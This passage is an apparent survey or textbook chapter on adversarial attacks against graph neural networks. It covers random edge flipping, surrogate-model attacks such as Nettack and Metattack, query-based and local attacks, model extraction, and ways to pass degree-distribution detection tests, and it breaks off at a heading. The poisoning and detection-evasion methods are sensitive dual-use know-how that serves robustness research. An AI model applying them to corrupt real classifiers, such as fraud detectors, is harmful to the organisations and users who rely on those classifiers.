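Regol and colleagues attacked 50 test nodes at a time before training a GCN. With 10 labelled papers per class on Cora, the GCN classified 51% of the attacked nodes correctly at β = 0.5 and 39% at β = 0.75. A neural network that ignored the edges classified 49% correctly, so at β = 0.75 the edges hurt the GCN's accuracy on these nodes more than they helped. This attack is much more concentrated than global Dice, which would rarely replace most of any one node's neighbours.

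### Choosing the edges less randomly

Several variants keep the basic rule but choose more carefully among the flips it allows. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* compared ordinary Dice with a version that concentrates on the training nodes, where 10% of the flips join two training nodes and 90% join a training node to a non-training node. Both versions used the true labels. On Cora, the location of the flips made little difference at low perturbation rates, but at r = 50% the concentrated version caused a misclassification rate 56% higher than ordinary Dice did. Flips near the training nodes distort the model's learned weights more.

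Other variants again aim to hide a group, which was the original purpose. *CRIME* (Saha and Dutta, 2026) chooses links by their betweenness, the share of shortest paths through the network that run along a link. It removes the internal links with the highest betweenness and adds the external links with the lowest. The paper reports that this hides groups up to 99.8% more effectively than Dice and runs faster. Because 99.8% is a best case, it is a poor measure of typical performance. The speed gain is surprising, since calculating betweenness requires finding shortest paths across the network, while Dice only picks links at random.

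Manatova and colleagues asked whether Dice can hide a community from a GNN. They used Deep Modularity Networks (DMoN), a GNN that learns to divide a graph into communities with high modularity. DMoN trains without labels and, unlike the algorithms in the 2016 tests, uses node features as well as links. Most of their analysis used synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes, in which they could control the share of each node's links that leave its community and how far apart the communities' features are. They gave Dice budgets from 1% to 100% of the target community's internal links.

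More changes hid the community better, but the result also depended heavily on the community's original links and features. Communities with many outside links and features similar to those of other communities were the easiest to hide. When half of all links already ran between communities and the features overlapped almost completely, the crowd score reached about 0.8. The spread score never exceeded about 0.175. A community with few outside links and distinctive features was the hardest to hide, because Dice doesn't change the features and the GNN can still use them to group the members.

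Deletions also hid communities better than additions did, whereas Waniek and colleagues found that the split between the two hardly matters. One possible reason is that DMoN is trained to maximise modularity, and in the earlier calculation a deletion lowered the group's contribution to modularity more than an addition did. This can't be the whole explanation, because several of the algorithms in the 2016 tests also maximise modularity. For homophily, however, insertions lower it faster than deletions do whenever h is above one half.

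To account for members' features, Manatova and colleagues developed FCom-DICE, which rewires structurally influential links instead of random ones and slightly adjusts some members' features. On the synthetic graphs and on networks from Facebook, Wikipedia and Bitcoin transactions, it matched or beat ordinary Dice with the same budget. The gains varied with the type of GNN and were largest for communities with few outside links and distinctive features, where ordinary Dice was least effective. Some of the advantage may come simply from being able to change features, which Dice cannot do.

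## Why does an attacker without access to the model train a surrogate?

Dice picks at random among the flips that its rule allows. An attacker who wants the most harmful flips has to rank them, and the natural measure is how much each one raises the victim's loss. With white-box access, the gradient of the loss L gives an estimate for every pair of nodes at once:

score(u,v) = (1 − 2·A[u,v]) · ∂L/∂A[u,v]

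The first factor is +1 if the flip would insert an edge and −1 if it would delete one. The second comes from working backwards through the model's layers, which requires the weights W₁ and W₂, and a black-box attacker doesn't have them.

With query access, an attacker could instead try flips one at a time and observe how the output changes. On Cora-ML, choosing a single flip this way would take about 3.9 million queries, one per pair of nodes. Choosing 399 flips one after another, the budget at r = 5%, would take about 1.6 billion. A direct attack on one node needs far fewer queries, because only 2,809 possible flips involve that node. Trial and error is impractical for a poisoning attack, because the owner would have to retrain the victim model on every candidate graph.

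### The surrogate procedure

The attacker knows the weights of a surrogate because they trained it themselves. They can compute its gradients, or retrain it, as often as they like without contacting the victim. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the graph, the node features and whatever labels are available.
2. Train a stand-in model on them, typically a GCN or a simplified version of one.
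3. Use the stand-in to predict the missing labels.
4. Search for flips that raise the stand-in's loss, up to the budget Δ.
5. Release the altered graph A′, so that the victim trains or predicts on it.

If θ stands for the surrogate's weights, steps 2 and 4 solve two problems in turn:

θ minimises L_train(θ; A, X)

A′ maximises L_attack(θ; A′, X), within Δ flips of A

L_train is the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, and L_attack measures the error on the nodes under attack. Neither line uses the victim model. In a poisoning attack, the second line must also account for how θ changes when a model is retrained on A′.

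Step 3 matters mostly for global attacks, which target nodes whose true classes the attacker doesn't know. The attacker uses the surrogate's predictions in place of those classes in L_attack. A wrong prediction can waste a flip. If the victim model makes the same mistake, the flip may even correct it by pushing the node out of the wrong class and into the right one.

The surrogate can be simpler than the victim because it is used only to rank flips. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) used the simplified GCN without the ReLU. Their attack, SGA, also uses only the part of the graph within two edges of the target. On PubMed it ran up to 1,976 times as fast as Nettack in direct attacks, and they report that the simplifications hardly weakened it.

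### Why flips should carry over

This approach assumes that models trained on similar data respond to similar changes. There is good reason to expect this of GNNs that average over neighbours, because a very dissimilar neighbour shifts the average whatever the weights are, and two models that learned the same task from the same papers should associate roughly the same words with each topic. The surrogate's loss doesn't have to match the victim's, as long as the edge flips the surrogate ranks highly also harm the victim.

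The assumption is weaker if the victim keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours', or discards edges between dissimilar nodes before training. It can also fail when the two models have the same design. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* showed this with Metattack on Cora, using 10% of the nodes for training and another 10% for validation, which developers normally hold back for tuning. At r = 20%, a GCN trained on the usual training nodes reached 55.9% accuracy, while one trained on the validation nodes of the same altered graph reached 80.5%.

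Metattack had concentrated its flips around the known training nodes. At r = 20%, its flips between training nodes outnumbered the original edges between them. Swapping the two sets left most of these flips where they mattered less. The swap is a fragile defence, since an attacker who expects it can spread the flips out. But it shows that much of a poisoning attack's strength may come from knowing which nodes have labels.

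### Querying the victim instead

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) avoids the surrogate by learning from the victim model's predictions. Its attack, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. The attack makes m edge changes, submits the altered graph and receives a reward of +1 if the victim model misclassifies the target and −1 if not. It needs only predicted labels, but can also use confidence scores as a more informative reward.

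RL-S2V avoids scoring every pair of nodes by splitting each flip into two choices. It picks one end of the edge, then picks the other end based on the first. On Cora-ML, this reduces the number of scores per flip from about 3.9 million to 5,619.

The main drawback is the number of queries needed. The attacker gets one reward per sequence of changes and can't tell which change helped, so learning takes many attempts, which a real service might limit or notice. Dai and colleagues reduce this problem by training one scoring function for all targets, which the attacker can then use on new nodes without further queries. The function is a GNN that predicts how well each flip will work. In that sense the attacker still trains a model of the victim, but of its response to edits rather than its ordinary predictions.

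Kohli and Sikdar's method needs only one query if that query returns the scores for every node. It computes the dominant eigenvector of Z·Zᵀ, where Z is the table of scores. This gives each node a weight according to how closely its scores follow the main pattern in the table. The attacker then adds fake nodes and links them to the real ones with strengths proportional to these weights. For a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, using X·W instead of Z would give the largest possible change in the output for a fixed budget of squared edge strengths. The attacker doesn't know W, so the method uses Z to approximate X·W.

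This needs far fewer resources than reinforcement learning, and Kohli and Sikdar point out that it avoids the risk that a surrogate generalises differently from the victim. However, it maximises the change in the scores, not the number of errors, and a large change may leave many predictions correct or even increase their confidence.

### Attacks that use only the graph

Some properties of a GNN follow from the graph itself. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, used this to choose nodes whose features are worth altering. Let M be the matrix of a random walk that moves from a node to itself or one of its neighbours with equal probability. The importance of node i is

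I(i) = Σ [Mᴸ](j,i), summed over all nodes j

This adds up the chances that a walk of L steps from each node ends at i. Suppose a central node has four neighbours with no other edges, and L = 1. A walk from each neighbour reaches the centre with probability 1/2, and a walk from the centre stays there with probability 1/5, so the centre's importance is 4 × 1/2 + 1/5 = 2.2. Each neighbour's importance is 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.7.

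The score works because, in a GCN that takes plain averages, the expected effect of i's features on j's output is proportional to the same walk probability. The proof assumes that every path through the ReLUs is equally likely to be active. The trained weights then contribute the same constant for every node, so the ranking doesn't depend on them.

In the experiments, the attacker altered 1% of the nodes but could not alter the 10% with the most connections. Choosing nodes with high scores raised the loss but soon stopped lowering accuracy, partly because the chosen nodes kept affecting the same targets. A corrected version of the attack, which spreads out its choices, lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 85.6% to 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for altering random nodes and 78.2% for altering the best-connected permitted nodes. The advantage was clearer against JK-Net, a seven-layer network,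 whose accuracy fell from 86.2% to 52.7%, compared with 60.7% when the attacker chose nodes by degree.

The score shows where to make changes, but not how to change the features there or which missing edge to insert. To choose the feature changes, Ma and colleagues averaged the victim's gradients over all nodes and used them to select 2% of the features and the direction in which to change them. They argue that a real attacker could get such coarse information from knowledge of the subject. That is plausible for spam, where some words are clear signs of it, but the experiments didn't test it.

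Spectral attacks do address the edges. Multiplying by Â acts as a filter on patterns in the graph, so an attacker can look for edge flips that distort this filter as much as possible. Kohli and Sikdar note that versions of this approach need no queries. However, a distorted filter doesn't guarantee wrong labels, a weakness similar to that of their own attack. Label-based rules such as Dice are designed to cause wrong labels, but they require every node's class.

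### How much the attacker still has to know

Hiding a model's weights gives little protection if its training data are public. On a citation benchmark, anyone can use the same graph and labels to train a GCN much like the victim. For this reason, many results that papers describe as "black-box" are grey-box. For example, Li and colleagues' work on SGA presents surrogates as the way to mount a practical black-box attack, but it gives the attacker the whole graph, the features and the true labels.

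*Black-box Gradient Attack* tested an attack, BBGA, that uses no true labels. BBGA trains the surrogate to predict groups found by spectral clustering, and spreads its edge flips by combining gradients from five sets of training nodes. At r = 20%, a GCN misclassified 23.9% of nodes on Cora and 30.3% on Cora-ML, only 2.6 and 5.5 percentage points more than with random insertions. The tests banned links between very dissimilar nodes, which probably weakened every attack. Even so, a surrogate seems to be much less useful when it is trained on guessed labels.

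At the other extreme, *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained a surrogate with access to only the edges around the targets. The table compares five attacks that flip edges without knowing the victim's weights.

| Attack | Graph data needed | True labels needed | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | All edges | Every node | None |
| Metattack | All edges and features | Training nodes | None |
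| BBGA | All edges and features | None | None |
| Blackknife | Edges at the targets, features of nearby and candidate nodes | Targets | None |
| RL-S2V | Edges and features around the targets | Targets used in training | Many |

### A surrogate built from local neighbourhoods

Blackknife attacks heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node and edge. In a film database, for example, movies link to actors and directors, and the victim model predicts each movie's genre. The attacker sees a target movie's own links but not its actors' other links. The attacker also knows the target's true genre and the features of a limited pool of possible new neighbours, but never queries the victim model while preparing the attack.

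A single neighbourhood contains too little data to train a surrogate, so Blackknife pools the neighbourhoods of all its targets. If two target movies share an actor, the pooled graph connects them, and the surrogate can learn from a slightly wider structure than either neighbourhood alone. The surrogate is a GNN with separate weights for each type of edge.

To choose changes, Blackknife gives each candidate a variable s between 0 and 1 and treats the edge as having the strength

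w = b + (1 − 2b)·s

where b is 1 for an existing edge and 0 for a missing one. Raising s therefore weakens an existing edge and strengthens a missing one. The attack adjusts these variables to raise the surrogate's score for the best wrong class relative to its score for the true class. It then rounds the result to at most c swaps, each of which deletes one edge and inserts another of the same type. The target's degree stays the same, so a defender can't detect the attack by counting its edges. Two further terms in the objective favour new neighbours with similar features and neighbourhoods that a detector would classify as clean.

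Gao and colleagues tested five victim models on three graphs, with one to three swaps per target. Blackknife had the highest average success rate in 41 of the 45 combinations. With three swaps, it changed between 54% and 84% of the originally correct predictions.

Some of the competing attacks had access to the entire graph. Having less access can't be an advantage in itself, so the gap must come from how the attacks choose edges or from how well the competing attacks suited these graphs. RL-S2V in particular gave erratic results. Its success rate against one victim on DBLP, a graph of authors and their papers, fell from 29% to 11% when its budget doubled.

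Comparing Blackknife's swaps with random ones is a better test of the surrogate. Against a victim model called HGT, three swaps chosen by Blackknife succeeded more often than three random ones, by 53 percentage points on ACM (a graph of papers), 28 on DBLP and 24 on IMDB (the film database). The success rates imply that random swaps still worked on about 32%, 41% and 39% of targets, perhaps because three swaps can replace most of a small neighbourhood, such as a movie's director and leading actors.

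The attack can apparently succeed without an accurate surrogate. In a separate test, a model given only one-hop neighbourhoods classified 92% of test nodes correctly on ACM but only 56% on IMDB. Blackknife still succeeded on 54% to 70% of its IMDB targets. These figures are not directly comparable, because the attack's surrogate trains on the true labels of the nodes it attacks.

Blackknife's access is local around each target but extensive in total. The experiments used the true labels of 10% of all nodes of the type under attack, whereas Kipf and Welling's model was trained on the labels of 5% of the nodes in Cora. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less suitable when the attacker can observe only a few targets. For example, a fraudster who knows only their own account could not train this surrogate.

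### Copying a model through queries

An attacker without labels can also ask the victim model to classify some nodes and train a surrogate on the answers. This is model extraction, which researchers usually study as a way to steal a commercial model. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve extraction attacks on ten graphs. Its main measure is fidelity, the percentage of test nodes that the copy and the original classify the same way, whether or not they are right.

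An attacker needs few queries to train a useful copy of the model. In one simple attack on Cora, querying 54 nodes gave a copy with 68.5% fidelity. Querying 2,031 nodes raised this to 87.5%, and querying all 2,708 raised it only to 88.7%. Most of the attacks ran in a few minutes, but one that reconstructs missing edges took 1.5 to 16 hours on the seven homophilous graphs.

On RomanEmpire, where only 29% of edges join nodes of the same class, the same attack reached 61.6% with 453 queries and 64.7% with all 22,662 nodes. Zhao and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the graph's structure, but their results suggest that the copy's design matters too. When the original was a GCN, a copy built as GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours', reached 82.7%. On AmazonRatings, the other heterophilous graph in the benchmark, the best attacks exceeded 93%.

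The attacker often won't know which architecture to copy. On Cora, choosing the wrong one made little difference, since the worst mismatch gave 83.3%, about 4 points below the matched case. On Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together, a GraphSAGE copy of a GCN reached 46% and a GCN copy reached 76%, although both figures varied widely between the three runs. A mismatch can also help. On a large citation graph, GraphSAGE copied a GAT, a model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, with 91% fidelity, while another GAT reached 81%.

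An attacker who flips edges needs the surrogate to react to those changes as the victim does, and high fidelity on the clean graph is weak evidence that it will. Averaged over seven homophilous graphs, the simple attack reached 83.8% fidelity with both features and edges, and 84.7% with features alone. A surrogate can therefore match most of the victim's predictions without the real edges, and may still respond differently when an edge changes.

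Experiments with watermarks show more directly that a surrogate can match most of a model's predictions without copying all of its behavior. A watermark is a secret set of inputs on which the owner has trained the model to give particular answers, so that stolen copies can be identified. On the Computers dataset, the typical copy of a model with one such watermark had a fidelity of 84.3%, yet the copies gave none of the secret answers. Edge flips may transfer better than watermarks, because they exploit the averaging that most GNNs share, while a watermark is an arbitrary response unrelated to the task.

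## How does a surrogate attack choose edges against one node?

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, attacks one target node at a time. Its surrogate does little more than average over neighbours. At each step, Nettack calculates how every permitted change would affect the surrogate's prediction for the target, then makes the most damaging change.

### The surrogate and its loss

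Retraining a model on every candidate graph would take too long, so Nettack takes two shortcuts. It uses the simplified, linear GCN without the ReLU as its surrogate:

Z = softmax( Â² X W )

It also trains W only once, on the clean graph, and keeps it fixed while the edges change.

The product XW has one row per node and one column per class, and each entry measures how strongly a node's own features point to a class. The surrogate's scores for a target t are a weighted sum of these rows, with the entries Â²[t,v] as weights. With W fixed, an attack on edges changes only these weights and leaves XW unchanged.

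Nettack tries to make this loss as large as possible:

L = max [Â²XW](t,c) − [Â²XW](t,c₀), over all classes c other than c₀

Here c₀ is the target's original class. An attacker who doesn't know the true class can use the predicted one. The loss is the surrogate's margin with the sign reversed, so it is negative while the surrogate still predicts c₀ and positive once another class overtakes it. The formula can leave out the softmax because log-softmax subtracts the same amount from every class score at a node, which doesn't change the difference between two classes.

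### The greedy search

The search has five steps:

1. List the permitted flips. In a direct attack, the target must be at one end of the edge.
2. Calculate the loss that the surrogate would have after each flip.
3. Make the flip that gives the highest loss.
4. Update the graph, the node degrees and the list of permitted flips.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a class A target has two class A neighbours, each with one other neighbour, also in class A. The attacker can delete the target's edges or connect the target to class B nodes, each with one class B neighbour. In XW, every node's score for its own class is 1 higher than its score for the other class. The GCN's weights then give the following losses.

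| Step | Loss before | Loss after an insertion | Loss after a deletion | Nettack's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.050 | −0.599 | −0.924 | Insert |
| 2 | −0.599 | −0.307 | −0.333 | Insert |
| 3 | −0.307 | −0.091 | −0.026 | Delete |
| 4 | −0.026 | +0.180 | +0.383 | Delete |

The surrogate's prediction changes at the fourth step. Insertions raise the loss more at first, but once the target has two class B neighbours, a deletion raises it more. The deletion removes support for class A and lowers the target's degree, which gives the class B neighbours more weight. An attacker who ranked the flips only once, on the clean graph, would make four insertions and finish with a loss of just 0.080.

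The new neighbour's other connections also affect the loss. If the class B node in the first step had a class A neighbour instead of a class B one, the insertion would raise the loss only to −0.834.

The search continues after the surrogate's prediction has changed. The extra edge flips widen the wrong class's lead, which probably helps the attack succeed on a victim model whose weights differ from the surrogate's.

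A greedy search can miss the best combination of flips, because it never takes a weak first flip to set up a strong second one. But checking every combination is impractical. For a target with three neighbours in Cora-ML, a budget of five flips allows about 1.5 quadrillion combinations, while the greedy search scores about 14,000 single flips.

### Scoring every flip cheaply

For Cora-ML, Â² has nearly eight million entries, so recalculating it for each candidate flip would be slow. Nettack needs only the target's row, where the entries for nodes more than two edges away are all zero.

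It doesn't have to recalculate that row from scratch either. Each entry has the form

Â²[t,v] = S(t,v) / √(d(t)·d(v)), where S(t,v) = Σ 1/d(k)

The sum runs over every node k in the middle of a two-step route from t to v, including routes that use a self-loop. Flipping the edge between nodes m and n changes only their degrees and the routes that use that edge. Nettack can therefore subtract the old terms for k = m and k = n, add the new ones and divide by the new degrees.

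In the example, the target and both its neighbours start with d = 3, so S(t,t) = 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 and Â²[t,t] = 1/3. The first insertion raises the target's d to 4 and adds a route through the new neighbour, whose d is now 3. S(t,t) becomes 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.25, and Â²[t,t] becomes 1.25/4, or about 0.31.

Each such update takes the same small amount of time however large the graph is, so the time for one step grows with the number of candidate flips and the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood.

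### Exact scores compared with gradients

Ranking the flips by gradient instead can lead to the wrong choice. In the third step of the example, the gradient predicts that an insertion would raise the loss by 0.449 and a deletion by 0.198. The true increases are 0.215 for the insertion and 0.280 for the deletion. The gradient overestimates the insertion's effect because the new edge raises the degrees at both ends as it grows to full strength, which dilutes its own weight.

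Nettack avoids such errors by calculating the loss after the whole flip. But its scores are exact only for the linear surrogate, so the flip with the best score may not be the best one against the victim model.

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) used another solution, called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of edge strengths between 0 and 1. In their example, 20 strengths gave a good approximation. On 100 random targets per graph, replacing ordinary gradients with integrated gradients reduced the share of targets still classified correctly from 4% to 0% on Cora-ML, from 6% to 1% on Citeseer and from 4% to 1% on PolBlogs. Ordinary gradients were therefore good enough for most targets, despite their errors.

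### The degree test

Nettack also rejects any flip that would noticeably change the graph's degree distribution. In many real networks this distribution roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with x edges is proportional to x^−α. The test fits one power law to the degrees in the clean graph, another to those in the altered graph and a third to both sets pooled. It then calculates

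Λ = 2·[ l(clean) + l(altered) − l(pooled) ]

where l is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted law gives to the observed degrees. If one law fits both graphs about as well as two separate laws do, Λ is close to zero. Nettack allows a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

This limit is strict. Two sets of degrees drawn from the same power law would exceed it about 95% of the time, and a conventional test at the 5% level would allow values up to about 3.84. In December 2021, Zügner and colleagues corrected a wrong sign in the likelihood formula in the paper and code, so older copies of the code may apply a slightly different limit.

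An attack that passes the test barely changes the overall degree distribution, but may change the graph greatly in other ways. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that repeatedly picking two edges and swapping their endpoints can rewire a whole graph without changing its degree distribution, in which case Λ would be exactly zero.

An attacker can also easily satisfy the test on purpose. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based global attack to generate four times as many edges as it needed, then kept the ones that least changed a given statistic. On Cora, they tested four statistics, including Λ. Noticeability scores fell by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most 2 percentage points of its effect and became slightly stronger when the statistic was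 Λ.

When Jo and colleagues chose edges this way, all four scores stayed near zero until the number of added edges reached 5% to 12% of the number in the clean graph. No score was statistically significant at the 5% level until the attacker had added at least 10%, which is more than 500 fake edges on Cora. Nettack's limit of 0.004 is much stricter than the 5% significance level and would stop an attack sooner. But a Nettack attack on one node makes only a handful of changes, and a statistic computed over thousands of nodes is poorly suited to detecting them.

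A defender who inspects the edges themselves has a better chance. Wu and colleagues give the example of a paper in Cora-ML with three neighbours. Nettack deleted its edge to a paper with similar words and connected it to two papers with which it shared no words. Papers in the clean graph seldom have many neighbours with no words in common with them. *DeepInsight* (2021) reports that Nettack also leaves a structural trace, because it tends to link its target to nodes with few edges and to increase the number of neighbours that the target shares with other nodes. The extended journal version of the Nettack paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), also identifies patterns in the attack's changes and describes them as a first step towards detection.

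### Results on the full graph

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. They randomly split each graph's nodes into 20% labelled and 80% unlabelled, then used half of the labelled nodes for training and the other half to decide when to stop. They repeated this for five splits.

The targets for each split were 40 unlabelled nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest, and 20 others chosen at random. The budget for each target was its degree plus 2. After each attack, the victim was trained from scratch ten times on the altered graph, so this was a poisoning attack even though the surrogate's weights came from the clean graph.

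The table shows the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly. The gradient attack and the random attack both changed the target's own edges. The random attack used true labels to connect the target to nodes from other classes.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
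| Random insertions | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, indirect | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

On Cora-ML, Nettack left 1% of targets correctly classified, compared with 61% for random insertions. Both attacks could surround a target with nodes from other classes, so the difference must come mostly from which changes they made. High-degree targets were only slightly harder to attack, since the budget grows with degree. In the 2026 re-evaluation by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack misled far fewer targets with a budget of one flip.

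The gradient attack came close to Nettack on the two citation graphs but did far worse on PolBlogs, where even random insertions beat it. Random insertions may work better on PolBlogs because it has only two classes, so every new neighbour pushes the prediction toward the same wrong class. On Cora-ML, random neighbours push it toward six different wrong classes.

Nettack's changes also misled two models that differ from the surrogate. One was a Column Network, another neural network that combines information from neighbours. The other was DeepWalk, which describes each node by the random walks that pass through it and ignores features. On Cora-ML, both classified between 82% and 84% of the targets correctly before the attack. Afterwards, the Column Network classified 17% correctly and DeepWalk 2%. On PolBlogs, the Column Network classified 47% correctly after the attack and DeepWalk 6%.

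### Edges or features?

The main version of Nettack could change features as well as edges, so its results don't come from edge flips alone. At each step it compared the best edge flip with the best feature change and made whichever raised the loss more. Both kinds of change counted towards the same budget.

Feature changes are easier to score because the loss is linear in X for any given wrong class c. Adding word i to node u changes the gap between the scores of c and c₀ by

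Â²[t,u] · (W[i,c] − W[i,c₀])

and removing the word has the opposite effect.

A second test limits which words Nettack can add to a paper. The test uses a network in which two words are linked if they occur together in at least one paper. Nettack can add a word only if one random step through this network, starting from a random word in the paper being changed, has a high enough chance of landing on it. Zügner and colleagues report that Nettack inserted words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian" into machine-learning papers with the test, and words such as "efforts" and "david" without it.

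Edge changes probably cause most of the damage. Attacks did heavy damage on PolBlogs, which has no features, and against DeepWalk, where only edges were changed. Wu and colleagues found that changing features alone usually failed to change a prediction. They explain that a new edge mixes in every feature of the new neighbour, whereas changing a word affects only one feature. In their example of the paper with three neighbours, Nettack could have changed features but changed only edges.

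Later software doesn't always use the original settings. GreatX, a library for attacks on graphs, turns feature changes off by default and sets the budget to the target's degree, without the extra 2. It also forbids deletions that would leave a node with no neighbours. Results for "Nettack" from a library with such defaults may therefore understate the effectiveness of the 2018 version, which allowed two more changes and could alter features as well as edges.

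### Attacking through neighbours

For the indirect attack, Zügner and colleagues chose five of the target's neighbours at random and let Nettack change only those. The budget was still the target's degree plus 2.

On Cora-ML, the GCN still classified 67% of the targets correctly, compared with 90% on the clean graph. Zügner and colleagues give 64% in their 2019 summary of the work. Random insertions at the target itself did more harm than these chosen changes one step away, so access to the target's own edges mattered more than a good method for choosing changes elsewhere.

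The indirect attack was weakest on PolBlogs, where the GCN still classified 86% of the targets correctly, probably because the average blog has 27 neighbours. Perturbing five of them leaves most of the target's neighbourhood intact, whereas five neighbours make up most or all of a typical Cora-ML paper's neighbourhood.

### Seeing only part of the graph

All these results assume that the attacker sees the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack on Cora-ML with only the part of the graph around the target. They started with the target's neighbours, then added nodes two edges away and so on, until the part contained 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the graph. They trained Nettack's surrogate on this part alone, then made the changes Nettack chose in the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

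Direct attacks still worked well with 10% of the graph, or about 280 papers, although they needed more changes than with the full graph. This fits the way Nettack scores edge flips, because the target's existing support depends on its two-hop neighbourhood, and the attacker needs only a few suitable papers from other classes to add as neighbours.

Indirect attacks were much more demanding. The attacker needed to see 75% of the graph to succeed, and Zügner and colleagues tested these attacks with up to 100 changes, compared with up to 10 for direct attacks. Limiting the attacker's view of the graph is also less realistic than it sounds, because even the smallest visible part includes all of the target's surroundings, and a fraudster may not be able to see the connections of strangers two steps away.

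### Does the target still belong to its original class?

With a budget of degree plus 2, an attacker can give a target more false neighbours than it has real ones. Gosch and colleagues argue that changes this large can alter a node's correct class as well as the model's prediction. They tested this on synthetic graphs with two classes, where they could calculate each node's most probable class from its features and edges.

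In one setting, the best possible classifier reached 68% accuracy with features alone and 92% with features and edges. Connecting each target to d + 2 nodes of the other class, where d is the target's degree, changed the most probable class for 99.4% of targets. A model that kept its original prediction would then usually be predicting a less probable class. In a second setting, where features alone gave 93% accuracy, the same attack changed the most probable class for 52% of targets. A single new edge changed it for only 9% of targets in the first setting and 2% in the second.

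How far this undermines Nettack's results depends on what the labels mean. Fake citations don't change a paper's topic, and a fraudster who befriends honest customers is still a fraudster, so the model's new prediction is wrong in both cases. But it may be the best prediction available to a model that treats every edge as genuine. If so, the error comes from that assumption, not from how the model weighs the edges.

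Outnumbering a node's real neighbours with false ones is also not enough to fool a GCN. Gosch and colleagues attacked Cora-ML with deliberately weak insertions, connecting each target paper to the papers in a single wrong class whose features were most similar to its own. The median paper with one neighbour withstood more than ten such changes. With a budget of only three changes per paper, Nettack caused nearly all papers with one neighbour to be misclassified.

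## How does a surrogate attack lower accuracy across the whole graph?

Nettack can surround one target node with false neighbours. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across the whole graph can't do this for every node, because a budget of r = 5% on Cora-ML allows only 399 edge flips for about 2,500 unlabelled nodes. But the model classifies all of those nodes with the same weights, so flips that make it learn bad weights can cause errors even on nodes far from any flipped edge.

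### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A global poisoning attack looks for the altered graph on which a newly trained model does worst:

maximise L_attack(θ*; A′, X), within Δ flips of A

where θ* minimises L_train(θ; A′, X)

The second line represents training the victim or, in practice, the surrogate. It is nested inside the first because each candidate graph A′ leads to its own weights θ*, so the attacker has to work out the trained weights before judging an edge flip. Zügner and Günnemann formulated this bilevel (two-level) problem for global attacks in 2019, and *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) uses the same formulation. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) also considers attackers who change training labels, with separate budgets for labels and edges.

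### How a few flips can spoil the weights

In the earlier example, the attacker added class B neighbours to a class A node with two class A neighbours, and the node's average score fell from 1 to 2/4, 1/5, 0/6 and −1/7. Suppose this is the only labelled node in the graph. The model has a single weight w, and it predicts class A for a node if w times the node's average is positive and class B if it is negative.

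Training starts from w = 0 and lowers the loss ln(1 + e^(−wm)), where m is the labelled node's average. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate (step size) of 1 gives w = m/2. On the clean graph, w is 0.5, and the model correctly classifies every node whose neighbours share its class. The four insertions lower w to 0.25, 0.1, 0 and −0.07. Once w is negative, the model misclassifies all of those nodes, however far they are from the false edges. Further training doesn't help, because it makes w more negative.

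A real model learns from many labelled nodes, so corrupting one would do much less than in this example. But a surrogate with fixed weights leaves out the effect of a false edge on training. If w stays at 0.5, a false edge at the labelled node has no effect on a distant node, and its gradient there is exactly zero.

### Differentiating through training

Zügner and Günnemann built Metattack to solve the two-level problem. It treats the adjacency matrix A as a hyperparameter, which is a setting that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Researchers in meta-learning already tuned such settings by calculating how a small change in the setting would alter the loss at the end of training. Metattack does the same calculation for every entry of A, but uses it to increase the loss.

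Gradient descent with learning rate α updates the weights like this:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α · ∂L_train(θ_t; A)/∂θ

After T steps, the attacker's loss depends on A in two ways, directly and through the final weights. The chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

dL_attack/dA = ∂L_attack/∂A + (∂L_attack/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

The first term is the ordinary gradient with the weights held fixed. The second contains dθ_T/dA, the effect of the graph on the learned weights, which comes from differentiating the update rule one step at a time:

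dθ_{t+1}/dA = (I − αH_t) · dθ_t/dA − α · ∂²L_train/∂θ∂A

Here I is the identity matrix and H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The recursion starts from dθ_0/dA = 0, because the initial weights are random and don't depend on the graph. At each step, the last term adds the graph's new influence on the weights, and (I − αH_t) carries forward the influence from earlier steps. Writing out all T steps this way is called unrolling the training.

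In the example, suppose the first false edge has a strength a that grows from 0 to 1. The labelled node's average is then (3 − a)/(3 + a), which initially falls by 2/3 per unit of a, so w initially falls by 1/3 per unit of a. For a distant class A node with an average of 1, the loss rises by 0.378 per unit fall in w. The meta-gradient is therefore 0.378 × 1/3, or about 0.126. This estimate is somewhat high, since adding the full edge raises the loss by 0.102, but the ordinary gradient would estimate no effect.

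### The greedy attack

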